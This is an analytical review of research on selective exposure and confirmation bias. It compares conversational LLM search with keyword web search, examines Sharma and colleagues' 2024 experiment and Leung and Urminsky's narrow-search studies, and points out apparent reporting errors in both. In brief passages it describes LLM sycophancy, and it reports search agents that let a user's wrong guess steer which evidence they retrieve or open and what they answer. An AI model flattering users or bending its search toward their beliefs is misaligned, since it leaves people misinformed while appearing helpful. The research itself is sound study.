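# Selective exposure in conversational LLM search compared with keyword web search

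## Selective exposure and the two kinds of search

Selective exposure is the tendency to seek out information that agrees with one's views and avoid information that does not. Psychologists have studied it since the 1950s, mostly by offering people a choice of articles or speeches and counting which ones they picked. For most of the internet's history, people have looked things up with keyword web search, where they type a short query and choose from a ranked list of links. Since 2023, many have turned to conversational LLM search. They put a question to a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text, then read its answer and ask follow-up questions.

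Switching from keyword search to conversational LLM search matters for selective exposure if it changes what people ask or what they read. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) found that participants asked more one-sided questions of a chat system than of a search engine. Explaining this result requires some older psychology and a fairly exact account of what each system does with a question.

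### What the older experiments measured

In the standard experiment, a participant first reports a view, such as on abortion, or makes a decision, such as whether the defendant in a mock trial is guilty. This initial position is their prior attitude. The researcher then offers a list of titles or abstracts, half of them consonant (agreeing with the prior attitude) and half dissonant (opposing it). Picking more consonant items than dissonant ones counts as selective exposure. In an early version from 1961, mothers said whether they thought heredity or environment mattered more in a child's development and then chose a speech to hear. They overwhelmingly chose the speech that supported their own view.

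Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, pooled 91 studies of this kind, with just under 8,000 participants. People preferred material that agreed with their views by an average of d = 0.36, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. That corresponds to odds of 1.92 to 1, so someone choosing between two articles would take the agreeable one about 66 times in 100. Albarracín said in a release from the Illinois News Bureau that close to one time in three, people "are willing to seek out the other side."

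The effect varied widely around the average, from 0.46 for political topics to 0.20 for business decisions. It was about twice as large for issues that touched people's enduring values as for issues that did not (0.51 against 0.24). In the eleven samples where dissonant material was more useful, as an opponent's arguments are to someone preparing for a debate, the effect reversed and participants preferred that material (d = −0.39). The amount of selective exposure a researcher finds therefore depends a good deal on what participants think they are searching for.

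The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. People committed to a view feel this discomfort when they meet a good argument against it, and can avoid it by reading only material that supports them. The pooled data only partly fit this theory. People whose view had just received support showed a weaker preference for material that agreed with them (0.16) than people who had received neither support nor challenge (0.38), as the theory predicts. But it also predicts that a recent challenge will strengthen the preference, and on average it did not (0.27). Hart and colleagues concluded that people choose what to read both to defend their views and to be right, and that defence is the stronger motive.

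### Questions that invite a "yes"

In all of these studies, people chose among materials provided by someone else. Hart and colleagues excluded experiments in which participants chose questions to ask, because a question can always have an unwelcome answer. A search query is much more like a question than a choice from a list, so the figure of 0.36 is a reasonable guide to how people choose links but a poor guide to how they write queries. The literature on confirmation bias is more relevant to queries.

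Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, reviewed that literature and used the term for seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor what one already believes. When seeking evidence, people tend to prefer questions whose answer will be "yes" if their belief is true. Peter Wason demonstrated this in a classic 1960 experiment. He told participants that the triplet 2-4-6 fitted a rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triplets. People tended to guess "successive even numbers" and test the guess with more successive even numbers. If the real rule is "any numbers in increasing order", every such test gets a yes, so none of them shows that the guess is wrong.

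Much the same happened when experimenters asked participants to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert. They chose questions that an extrovert would answer with a yes, some of which an introvert would answer the same way. Interviewees also tended to go along with whatever the question assumed, so the interviewer could collect confirmation that the interview itself had produced. (Language models have a related failing, sycophancy, which is a tendency to side with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or balance.)

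Confirmation bias can also affect how people interpret evidence they already have, when they give more weight to the part that agrees with them or read ambiguous material as agreeing. In one experiment that Nickerson describes, researchers showed two groups the same videotape of a child taking a test, so neither group selected its evidence. The group that believed she came from a well-off family judged her abilities to be above her grade level, while the group that believed she came from a poor family judged them to be below it.

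Neither form requires bad faith. Nickerson treats the bias as mostly unwitting, and people show it even for hypotheses they have no stake in, such as the number rule in Wason's 2-4-6 task. One-sided searching is therefore hard to explain by dissonance alone, since a number rule doesn't threaten anyone's beliefs. In 1962 N. E. Wetherick pointed out that a triplet in Wason's task does not show what the person who proposed it was trying to test. For example, 3-5-7 might be an attempt to confirm "numbers going up by two" or to rule out "even numbers". Search queries are ambiguous in the same way. The query "benefits of universal health care" might come from a supporter looking for arguments, an opponent checking the other side's case, or an undecided person who will look up the drawbacks next. Comparing queries with prior attitudes removes some of this ambiguity, but researchers still have to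 guess the motive from the behaviour.

### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

"Filter bubble" and "echo chamber" are popular terms for what one-sided information might produce. In a filter bubble, software selects what people see. Eli Pariser coined the term because he worried that personalised search results and news feeds would quietly drop whatever a user was unlikely to want. In an echo chamber, people hear mainly from the like-minded, often because they chose whom to follow or talk to. This can happen without an algorithm, for example in a village.

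Researchers disagree about how common selective exposure and echo chambers are. Sharma and colleagues cite work suggesting that selective exposure is rarer in practice than the theory implies, that some people seek out opposing views, and that a wider choice of sources can make this easier. The disagreement is partly due to differences in method. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (2024) covers 129 studies and reports that those based on homophily (the tendency of similar people to connect) or computational methods often support the existence of echo chambers, while those that look at people's wider media diet tend to challenge it. Both sets of findings could be right, since a person can follow only like-minded people on one social network and still watch the evening news.

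If people see mostly information they agree with, that is also weak evidence that they choose it over opposing information. In 1965, Jonathan Freedman and David Sears argued that people mostly encounter agreeable information because their surroundings are full of it, regardless of what they would pick if offered both sides.

Neither term fits chat search very well. A chat system can give a one-sided answer simply by responding to the wording of a one-sided question, even when it has no profile of the user and no like-minded friends are involved.

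### From a query to a page of links

A supporter of universal health care who wants to read about it using keyword search types a short query, typically two to four words. The search engine matches the query against its index, ranks the matching pages and displays each with a title and a short preview. The user clicks a link, reads some or all of the page, and then goes back to the list or types a new query.

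A prior attitude has four ways into this loop:

- **The query.** "Universal health care benefits" and "universal health care costs" are likely to bring up different pages.
- **The choice of link.** Titles and previews often give away which side a page is on, so this step closely resembles the classic experiments.
- **The reading.** The user can skim the dissonant page and study the consonant one, or believe one and pick holes in the other.
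- **The next query.** What the user has just read, and how they took it, affects what they think to ask.

The search engine's ranking also affects which links people choose. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From SERPs to Sound*, review evidence that people click on, trust and rely on higher-ranked results more than lower ones. A reader may miss an opposing view simply because it is ranked low.

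### From a message to a written answer

Chat search commonly works by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents for a query and a language model writes its answer from them. The system that Sharma and colleagues built for their experiment is a small example. When a participant sent a message, the software searched a database for passages close to it in meaning, even if they didn't share its exact words. It then put those passages in the model's prompt, along with the conversation so far and an instruction to answer from the retrieved text. Each follow-up went through the same steps with a longer history. One version of the system added links to the sources.

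Commercial systems add more steps between the user's message and the answer. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The model first determines whether to search at all, and models differ widely in how often they do. Given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 14% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. Without a search, the answer comes entirely from what the model learned in training.

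If the model does search, it rewrites the user's message into short queries, often several. In the donated logs, nearly 80% of the users' messages had more than 20 terms, while almost all the generated queries had fewer than 15. About 80% of the terms in the first round of queries could be traced to the conversation history and about 30% to the latest message (the two overlap). An opinion that the user voiced several messages ago can therefore still affect what the system looks up now, whereas a single keyword query has no earlier messages to draw on.

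The searches returned an average of 14 pages per message on DeepSeek and 43 on ChatGPT. ChatGPT's answers cited 13% of the retrieved pages, DeepSeek's 34% and Grok's under 2%. Amani and colleagues also found that at least 15 to 20% of the claims in the answers matched none of the retrieved pages, and suggest that these claims came from the model's training. Users would have a hard time telling from an answer what it had left out.

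### Who chooses the sources

Of the four points where selective exposure can enter a search, the choice of link changes most. A chat user can still open the cited pages, but has less reason to. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Kaiser and colleagues in which people had to find the best of several options with either Google or ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users visited fewer outside websites and did no worse at the task. Visiting fewer sites saves effort when a question has a best answer, but on a contested political question it means that the user mostly reads the model's summary of the sources.

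So the user's preferences among links matter less, though the user's opinion can still influence which results the model selects. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this with models that write their own queries and choose which results to open. They invented small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so that the models could not answer from memory, and asked a factual question about each collection. In some runs, the user also offered a wrong guess, saying they were unsure and wanted it checked.

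The nine models with usable results reacted very differently. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the wrong guess reduced accuracy by 43.5 percentage points and reduced by 55.5 points the share of runs in which any evidence for the right answer turned up. Qwen3-Next usually still retrieved the opposing evidence but opened it much less often. Three other models lost accuracy mainly in runs where they opened the evidence and still answered wrongly, which looks like the weighing form of confirmation bias. Xiao and Yu detected no effect in three of Anthropic's models, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

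The experiment used made-up facts with a correct answer, which are very different from an argument about health care. The search tool also matched keywords, so a model that repeated the user's wrong name in its query would retrieve pages about the wrong person. Still, the experiment shows that having the model choose sources instead of the user does not by itself stop the user's beliefs from affecting which sources get read, and whether it does seems to depend on the model.

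### Two opposing expectations

Before they ran their comparison, Sharma and colleagues saw reasons to expect either more or less selective exposure in conversational search than in web search. An earlier study of spoken search, with a human intermediary in place of the machine, had found that people phrased their requests in longer and more varied ways than they do with a search engine. Longer, more subjective requests leave more room for opinion, so chat might draw out views that a three-word query would not. On the other hand, a neutral model combines several articles into one answer, and the user doesn't have to choose among them, so a reader who would have clicked only on the agreeable link still gets some of the other side.

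The two expectations concern different steps, so both can be true. A person could ask more slanted questions in a chat and still read a more balanced page. Much depends on how closely the retrieval follows the slant of the question and whether the model corrects for that slant when it writes the answer.

The two kinds of search are also getting harder to compare. *Personality over Precision* (2025) notes that Google has built generative AI into its search, while ChatGPT can draw on live web results. Someone who types keywords into Google today may well read an AI-written summary before reaching the first link.

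## The experiment that compared chat search with web search

Sharma and colleagues had people do the same small research task on one of three search systems and compared the queries they wrote. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Of the 124 people who started, 115 finished and passed an attention check. All were fluent English speakers from the United States, and the median participant was between 25 and 34 years old and had a bachelor's degree.

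The researchers assigned each participant one of three policy questions at random:

- Should the US government provide universal health care?
- Should sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with federal immigration enforcement, receive federal funding?
- Should student loan debt be eliminated through forgiveness or bankruptcy?

The researchers took the questions from ProCon.org, a website that collects arguments on controversial issues. They wanted questions on which most people already had an opinion but still had something to learn.

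Participants first rated their attitude on a six-point scale with no midpoint, so everyone had to take a side. The experiment needed this because a query can only agree or disagree with a participant's view if the participant has one. Forcing a choice also grouped people who barely leaned one way with people who had firm convictions.

Participants then searched using only their assigned system. After at least three queries, they could move to a separate page and write an essay of 50 to 100 words. Finally, they rated their attitude again and read two new articles on the topic, one consonant and one dissonant. For each article, they rated how much they agreed with it, how much they trusted it and how extreme they found its position.

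Forty people used web search, 38 used a chat system and 37 used the same chat system with links to its sources. For each topic, all three systems searched the same 47 documents, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and 9 were neutral. The web search returned a list of articles, showing the title and first 200 characters of each. In both chat systems, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 was instructed to stay neutral and wrote an answer from the retrieved passages. Participants rated all three systems about equally unbiased, averaging 3.04 on a five-point scale where 3 meant neutral.

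### Scoring the queries

The participants wrote 391 queries in total. Two researchers classified them as consonant, dissonant, neutral or "non-query", without knowing which system each query came from. Both coded a random fifth of the queries and agreed almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa was 0.91; it measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1). One of them then coded the rest.

The confirmatory query score for each person is:

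**score = 100% × (consonant queries − dissonant queries) ÷ all queries**

Suppose a supporter of funding for sanctuary cities enters three queries: "benefits of federal funding for sanctuary cities", "how many sanctuary cities are there" and "why do people support sanctuary cities". The first and third are consonant, the second is neutral and none is dissonant, so the score is 100% × (2 − 0) ÷ 3, or about 67%. If the last query had been "arguments against funding sanctuary cities", the score would have been 100% × (1 − 1) ÷ 3, or zero.

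Three purely factual queries would also score zero, so a zero can mean either that someone took no side or that they looked at both sides equally. The score is also coarse, because with three queries per person it can only be 0, ±33, ±67 or ±100%.

The score also counts only the slant visible in the wording. Longer messages leave more room for opinion, so some of any difference between chat and web search could come from people revealing more of what they wanted, rather than wanting something different. The coders may also have guessed which system a query came from by its length and chatty style, even though the queries weren't labelled. With agreement as high as 0.91, this probably didn't distort the coding much, though two coders can share the same bias.

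### Half a query per person

Chat users asked more one-sided questions. The average score was 1.46% for web search, 15.00% for chat and 16.15% for chat with references. The table shows this result and the five other outcomes that Sharma and colleagues had made predictions about. The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the choice of system had no effect, and the researchers counted anything below 0.05 as statistically significant.

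| Outcome | Web search | Chat | Chat with references | Difference between systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory query score | 1.46% | 15.00% | 16.15% | Significant (p = 0.01) |
| Attitude change toward the side already held, in scale points | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.08 | Not significant (p = 0.60) |
| Consonant minus dissonant sentences in the essay | 35.39% | 34.77% | 34.83% | Not significant (p = 0.998) |
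| Agreement with the consonant article minus the dissonant one | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 | Significant (p = 0.002) |
| Trust in the consonant article minus the dissonant one | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.89 | Significant (p = 0.03), but only chat with references differs clearly from web search |
| Perceived extremeness of the consonant article minus the dissonant one | −0.53 | −1.11 | −1.08 | Not significant (p = 0.21) |

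Multiplying each group's query score by its average number of queries converts the scores into queries per person. Web searchers wrote an average of 3.15 queries each, and the two chat groups wrote 3.53 and 3.54. This gives about 0.05 net consonant queries per person in web search and a little over 0.5 in chat. The difference is about one extra net query in favour of the searcher's existing view for every two people who used chat instead of web search.

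Across whole groups, this is a surplus of roughly 2 consonant queries out of 126 in web search, 20 out of 134 in plain chat and 21 out of 131 in chat with references. The main result therefore depends on how a few dozen queries were coded.

The standardised effects sound larger, at d = 0.76 for plain chat against web search and d = 0.60 for chat with references against web search. Sharma and colleagues call these medium to large. Both descriptions are correct, because d measures a difference relative to how much people's scores vary, and most scores were not far from zero. Chat with references had the smaller effect despite its higher average because its scores varied much more (a standard deviation of 31.58 points, against 20.62 in plain chat). These effects can't be compared with the d = 0.36 that Hart and colleagues found for choosing articles, which measures how strongly people prefer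 agreeable material rather than how much one group's slant exceeds another's.

The paper's text overstates how one-sided people's queries were overall. It reports that 20.16% of all participants' queries were consonant and 5.16% were dissonant, but these figures almost certainly describe the plain chat group alone. The difference between them is exactly 15.00 points, which is that group's score, whereas the average across all 115 people, weighted by group size, is about 10.7 points. The text's overall ratings of extremeness have the same problem. The error doesn't affect the comparisons between systems, and the effect sizes for queries can be reproduced from the published averages and standard deviations.

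If the two percentages do belong to plain chat, about three-quarters of the queries in that group took neither side. The rest took the user's own side about four times as often as the other.

### Opinions and essays did not differ

Participants' opinions changed little after searching, by an average of less than a tenth of a point on the six-point scale in every group. Their essays were equally one-sided in all three groups. The share of sentences supporting the writer's prior attitude exceeded the share opposing it by about 35 percentage points, or between two and three sentences in an essay of about seven.

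Sharma and colleagues suggest that the neutral chat system still gave fairly balanced information, which kept the more one-sided questions from skewing the essays. Another possibility is that people wrote what they already thought, regardless of what they read. The experiment had no group that wrote an essay without searching first, so it could not test this.

The lack of a difference is also less certain than p = 0.998 suggests. Essays varied so much from person to person that the experiment could easily have missed a 15-point gap between chat and web search, as large as the gap in queries. The result for attitudes is a little more informative. A 95% confidence interval for the difference between plain chat and web search, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about −0.3 to +0.4 points. A large shift in opinion from one short session therefore looks unlikely,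 though a small one remains possible.

Everyone tended to agree more with the consonant new article than with the other one, but the gap was about one point wider among chat users than among web search users (the largest possible gap was four points). This was the statistically strongest result in the experiment, with d = 0.63 for plain chat and 0.78 for chat with references.

We can't tell whether chat widened this gap or web search narrowed it, because nobody rated the articles without having searched first. Web searchers had opened original articles, including some that opposed their views, and this may have made the next opposing article easier to accept. If so, chat itself did no harm, but replacing web search with chat would still lose that benefit.

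The result for trust is weaker. Chat users' trust was more lopsided than web searchers', but the difference was significant only for chat with references. The paper's text gives p = 0.04 for that comparison, while its results table marks it as below 0.001. The text is probably right, since the table also seems to misprint the same group's standard deviation as 1.78, when the reported effect size of 0.65 requires about 0.78. For extremeness, the averages moved in the predicted direction, but not significantly.

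Sharma and colleagues group all five of these outcomes under "opinion polarization", which they define as moving further in the direction of one's existing attitude. By that definition, attitude change is the most direct measure, and it showed no effect. The article ratings are evidence that people reacted to new material in a more partisan way. That could affect what they believe later, but the experiment did not follow anyone past the final survey.

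The paper also says that the biased querying led to the polarised reactions. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that chat users scored higher on both. Showing that one led to the other would require at least checking whether the people who asked one-sided questions also reacted in a more partisan way. Sharma and colleagues compared the groups on each outcome separately and did not report such a test.

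### What else differed between the systems

The web search and the chat system differed in how they found articles as well as in their interface. The web search used an algorithm called Double Metaphone, which turns each word into a code for its approximate pronunciation and looks for words with the same code. A search for the misspelled "sanctuery" would therefore still find "sanctuary", but a search for "advantages" could miss an article that only used the word "benefits". The chat system searched by meaning, so it would be more likely to find that article.

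Sharma and colleagues consider the comparison fair because chat answers drew on the same articles that web search would have retrieved for the same query. That can't be true in general. Both systems searched the same 47 documents, but their retrieval methods were so different that they must often have found different ones.

Chat users could also ask follow-ups such as "what about the costs?", because their system kept the conversation history. It's hard to say which way these differences shifted the result. If the web search often returned a poor list, participants may have spent their second and third queries trying other neutral keywords, which would lower their scores for reasons that have little to do with chat. Modern search engines do much better than matching by sound, so the gap might be smaller with one of those. The web search can't have been useless, though, because its users reported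 becoming more familiar with their topic by 0.75 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.50 and 0.32 in the two chat groups, although the difference wasn't significant.

The requirement to enter at least three queries may also have contributed to the gap. Web searchers averaged 3.15, so most of them stopped as soon as they were allowed to. A web searcher with a list of links can reword the first query to get a second. A chat user who has just read a general summary of the debate has to think of something else to ask, and an argument for their own side may come to mind first. This is speculation, but it would produce a gap like the one in the experiment, and the requirement doesn't apply outside the lab, where people can stop after one question.

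Comparing only the first queries would settle part of this. Participants wrote them before seeing any results, so neither the retrieval method nor the history could have affected them. If chat users' first queries were already more one-sided, the cause would have to be the interface or what people expect from a chatbot. If the difference appeared only with the second or third query, the answers would be a more likely cause. Sharma and colleagues report one score per person, pooled over the whole session, so the published results fit either explanation.

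The experiment doesn't show which feature of chat was responsible for the difference in scores either. Sharma and colleagues propose that chat queries are longer and more expressive, that chatting resembles social interaction, and that people accommodate their conversation partner. They had expected longer, more expressive queries, and they quote some talkative ones that fit. But they did not vary query length or how human the system seemed, or test whether either one accounted for the difference.

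The query score also doesn't measure selective exposure later in a search, when people choose links or skim an answer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparable way to measure these steps, so the claim that chat increases selective exposure is accurate for the questions people asked but only a guess about the information they absorbed.

### How far to trust the numbers

An experiment with about 40 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about d = 0.64, and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones. This is one reason to treat the null results as weak evidence of no effect. The small groups also make the positive results less precise. A rough 95% interval for the difference in query scores runs from 5 to 22 points for plain chat and from 3 to 26 points for chat with references. The true effect of plain chat could be as small as one extra consonant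 query for every five people.

Testing six predictions also raises the chance of a false positive. Sharma and colleagues adjusted for comparing several pairs of groups within each outcome, but not for testing six outcomes. Under a strict Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, the agreement result remains significant at about 0.01, but the query result narrowly misses significance at about 0.06. That standard may be too strict for the query result, since it was their first hypothesis and they had predicted its direction.

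The two chat groups had almost the same score, which suggests that the figure of around 15% wasn't a fluke of one group. But the two comparisons aren't independent confirmations of the effect, because both use the same 40 web searchers. If those people happened to be unusually even-handed, both measured gaps are too large. The web searchers' scores are compatible with a true average of up to about 6%, which would cut the gap for plain chat by a third.

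Other research on web search gives mixed evidence about what that average should be. Leung and Urminsky (2025) report in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* that people's prior beliefs influence their search terms on platforms that include Google. By contrast, a Swiss study found that people's voting intentions in a referendum on limiting the economy's environmental impact had no effect on the search queries they chose or wrote. Bruns (2025) describes this study in *No Evidence for Selective Exposure in Search Query Formulations*, based on a conference talk by Victoria Vziatysheva. Web searchers' near-zero score is therefore plausible, but it would be unwise to assume that keyword queries are normally neutral.

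The setting was also narrow. In each session, participants made three or four queries over a few dozen documents, then wrote an essay. The topics were three American policy questions. Having to write an essay may have encouraged people to collect arguments for their side, and people who are only curious may search differently. But all three groups had the same task, so it can't by itself explain the difference between them. The chat system dates from 2023, when most people had little practice with chatbots, but Sharma and colleagues controlled statistically for how often participants used them, along with demographics, topic and prior attitude.

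### No direct replication

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication between 2024 and 2026, which would test new participants on both kinds of search and code their queries the same way. The paper's second experiment, which used an opinionated chat system, doesn't qualify because it had no web search group and its neutral group was the same 75 chat users from the first experiment.

Sharma and colleagues nonetheless won a Best Paper award for the study at CHI 2024, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. *ConSearcher* (2026), a paper about chat search in online communities, uses their retrieval method and cites them as having found that such tools "can increase people's selective exposure and opinion polarization". The results for queries and article ratings support this summary much better than the results for attitudes and essays do.

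*Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later comparison. The researchers asked 194 people to use either a search engine or a chatbot to research a debated statement, such as "Bottled water should be banned" or "Students should have to wear school uniforms". Both tools were more realistic than the ones from 2023. The search engine used live web results from Brave, the chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, and participants only had to enter one query. The researchers also preregistered their hypotheses, which Sharma and colleagues do not mention doing.

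Opinions changed about equally with both tools. Among chatbot users, 66.3% kept the same attitude, 16.3% strengthened it, 12.2% weakened it and 5.1% switched sides. For the search engine, the figures were 67.7%, 17.7%, 11.5% and 3.1%. Yu and colleagues had predicted that chatbot users would learn fewer new arguments and reason less critically about the topic, but found no significant difference on either measure. The attitude results support the null result for attitudes in the earlier experiment, with more people and a newer model. About 70% of the participants lived in sub-Saharan Africa, so they also extend that result beyond the United States. But Yu and colleagues did not report whether participants' queries favored one side, so their experiment neither confirms nor contradicts the main finding.

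Two other randomised comparisons measured different outcomes. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), people researched facts about issues that concerned British voters, and those who used a chatbot learned as much as those who used a search engine. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), people looked for live events and did worse with chat alone than with ordinary filters. The paper's explanation is that chat users had to write queries based on what they believed was available, and the model's results then reflected those beliefs. This resembles the worry about political searches, although the participants in that experiment had no opinions to defend.

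Studies of chat alone can show whether one-sided prompts are common. *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?* analysed what people wrote to ChatGPT about political topics, in samples of 508 and 533, and found "limited evidence of selective exposure" in their prompts. Both samples are much larger than the 2024 experiment's 75 chat users. The two results may still be compatible. Most queries in that experiment's plain chat group were also neutral, and a study without a web search group can't show whether people are more one-sided in chat than in web search.

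A smaller study by Evelyn Jonas suggests that people may also be learning to guard against the problem. About 50 Germans who were sceptical of nuclear power watched a video in favour of it and then looked for more information with ChatGPT. Bruns (2026), in *Patterns in the Use of ChatGPT for Information Validation*, reports from Jonas's conference talk that more than half of their prompts were neutral. Participants expected ChatGPT to agree with them and worded their questions to avoid this. If such habits are also common when researchers aren't watching, they could shrink the gap that Sharma and colleagues found.

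A good replication would use the same retrieval method behind both interfaces and report the score for each query in order. It would also need more people, about 130 per group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap half as large as the original. Yu and colleagues already have logs of every query and prompt from 96 search engine users and 98 chatbot users, so a quicker first step would be to code each one by the side it favors.

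## How prior beliefs enter search terms on any platform

Chat looked one-sided in the 2024 comparison partly because the web searchers' queries were almost perfectly balanced. If keyword queries normally lean toward the searcher's own view, chat would look less one-sided by comparison. Leung and Urminsky provide the most useful evidence on this, from 21 studies with 9,906 participants. They compared people's beliefs with their search terms on topics from caffeine to crime rates, and each time the terms reflected those beliefs, though never strongly.

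The narrow search effect occurs when beliefs persist after a search because people ask one-sided queries and the system returns one-sided results. A query is directionally narrow if it presumes one side of a question, as "caffeine health risks" does. A query about the height of the Eiffel Tower is also narrow, but it doesn't favor a side, and a single number is a good answer.

### Six topics and a food of one's choice

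In Study 1a, 768 people rated their beliefs about six topics, such as whether caffeine is good or bad for health, then wrote the term they would type into Google to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypotheses rated the direction of each term from 1 to 7, and terms rated off the midpoint were classed as directionally narrow. The share of narrow terms ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic impact of coronavirus. On every topic, the direction of people's terms correlated with their beliefs, from r = 0.13 for caffeine and crime rates to r = 0.24 for coronavirus.

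The correlations are low partly because most terms didn't lean at all. Suppose that participants split evenly between two views and that all slanted terms lean equally far. Then

**r = √f × (a − b)**

where f is the share of terms that are slanted, a is the share of those that agree with their author and b is the share that disagree. For gas prices, r was 0.23 and f was 16%, so a − b is 0.23 ÷ 0.4, or about 0.58. That means roughly 79 in 100 slanted terms agreed with their author. The lowest figure is for caffeine, at 63 in 100. So most people wrote a neutral term, and the rest usually favoured what they already believed.

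In Study 1b, 713 people named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, rated their beliefs about it and wrote a search term. The correlation between beliefs and search terms rose to 0.34. This may be because people care more about questions they pick themselves, but part of the correlation may reflect differences between foods rather than between people. Someone who picks diet soda will probably suspect that it's unhealthy and search for its risks, while someone who picks green tea will probably suspect that it's healthy and search for its benefits. Study 1a avoids this problem because everyone searched for the same things.

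Searches outside the lab look similar. Leung and Urminsky took the 73 most common caffeine-related searches from Google's advertising tool, and independent coders rated 26% of them as directionally narrow, compared with 25% of the caffeine terms in Study 1a. In the weeks after the 2020 US presidential election, people in more Republican states were more likely to search for "Trump won" or "Trump win" than for the Biden equivalents (r = 0.53 across states). The election data are weaker evidence because state totals don't show who typed what, and a sceptic checking a claim can type the same words as a believer.

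### Confirming a belief without meaning to

A person who types "caffeine health benefits" may be looking for support for a belief, or may be using the words that came to mind. When Leung and Urminsky asked participants in the food study about their motives, only 8% said they had meant to confirm what they believed. Excluding those participants barely lowered the correlation, from 0.34 to 0.31.

Whether one-sided results are a problem depends on the searcher's motive. In Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), a podcast interview, Urminsky gives the example of someone who searches for facts to win an argument with a friend. That person wants one-sided results, but they are a problem for someone who wanted both sides and got only one because of how they happened to phrase the question.

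People may not know their own motives, or may not want to admit them, so 8% is probably too low. But the result fits Wason's number task, where nobody had a stake in their guesses. It's less clear that the result holds for politics. Leung and Urminsky chose topics people were likely to be curious about, and Urminsky expects that questions about "hot-button political issues" would produce quite different answers. Universal health care and sanctuary cities, two of the topics in the 2024 comparison, fit that description much better than caffeine does.

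Searching to confirm a belief can also weaken it. *Can "Googling" correct misbelief?* reports that, among participants inclined to believe a piece of misinformation, an instruction to search for confirmation produced the largest drop in belief. Misinformation may be a special case, since a search for evidence of a well-known false claim often turns up articles debunking it. A search for "caffeine health benefits" would not meet an equivalent correction, because caffeine does have some health benefits.

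### Assigning the search term at random

Many people who search for the benefits of caffeine already think well of it, so their favorable views afterwards don't show that the search had any effect. In Studies 2a to 2f, Leung and Urminsky therefore randomly assigned 1,658 people across the six topics to search Google for one of two opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Random assignment makes the two groups' prior beliefs the same on average, so a difference afterwards must come from the assigned term or the results it brought up.

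The groups differed on all six topics, always in the direction of their assigned term. The effect was largest for nuclear energy (d = 1.39) and caffeine (1.08), followed by bitcoin (0.69), gas prices (0.54), coronavirus (0.50) and crime rates (0.29).

Typing "caffeine health risks" might make people think worse of caffeine even if they never read the results. To test this, Leung and Urminsky gave 251 other people one of three caffeine terms and showed them all the same balanced page of Google results. Beliefs didn't differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.52). With about 84 people per term, the test could easily have missed a small effect of the wording, but not one near 1.08. It covered only caffeine, so the small effect for crime rates is less certain.

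The effects are also differences between groups that searched with opposite slanted terms. In the caffeine study, the "benefits" group averaged 5.06 on a seven-point scale, the "risks" group 3.51, and a third group that used a balanced term 4.43. A slanted term therefore moved the average by 0.6 to 0.9 points compared with a balanced one. Outside the experiment, only about a quarter of people wrote a slanted caffeine term.

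Urminsky attributes the difference in results to separate "pockets" of information on the web. Pages about the benefits of caffeine and pages about its risks overlap very little, even when both are on the same website. A search for caffeine's "health effects" brings up a mixture of both.

Study 2g repeated the test with foods that people chose themselves. Its 674 participants wrote their own search terms, but a custom search engine ignored these and showed Google results for either the food's "health benefits" or its "health risks". People who saw the benefits rated the food healthier (4.30 against 3.62). The difference is statistically significant, but the effect is small to moderate, since the reported t value of 4.51 implies a d of about 0.35. The paper reports d = 1.97, but this is almost certainly the standard deviation, which works out to about 1.96 from the same figures.

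### The same terms in ChatGPT

For Study 3, Leung and Urminsky entered the two opposite terms for each of four topics into ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and randomly assigned each of 774 people to read one of the answers. Readers' beliefs again shifted in the direction of the query, even though the answers explicitly included points from the other side. The answer on caffeine's health benefits, for example, included a warning that too much can cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat. Urminsky told Chicago Booth Review that the answers had perhaps three paragraphs on what the query asked for, followed by a caveat. Readers seem to have responded to the overall balance of the answer, which the caveat wasn't enough to change.

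The table puts these results beside those for Google.

| Topic | Directionally narrow terms | Correlation of belief and term | Effect of assigned term, Google (d) | Effect of assigned term, ChatGPT (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 | Printed as 0.1, probably at least 0.48 |
| Gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
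| Coronavirus | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 | Not tested |
| Bitcoin | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 | Not tested |

The ChatGPT figure for caffeine, a d of 0.1, can't be right. The paper reports p below 0.001 for all four topics, but with about 194 readers per topic, a d that small would give a p-value near 0.5. If the reported p-value is correct, d must be at least about 0.48, and the printed figure is probably missing a digit.

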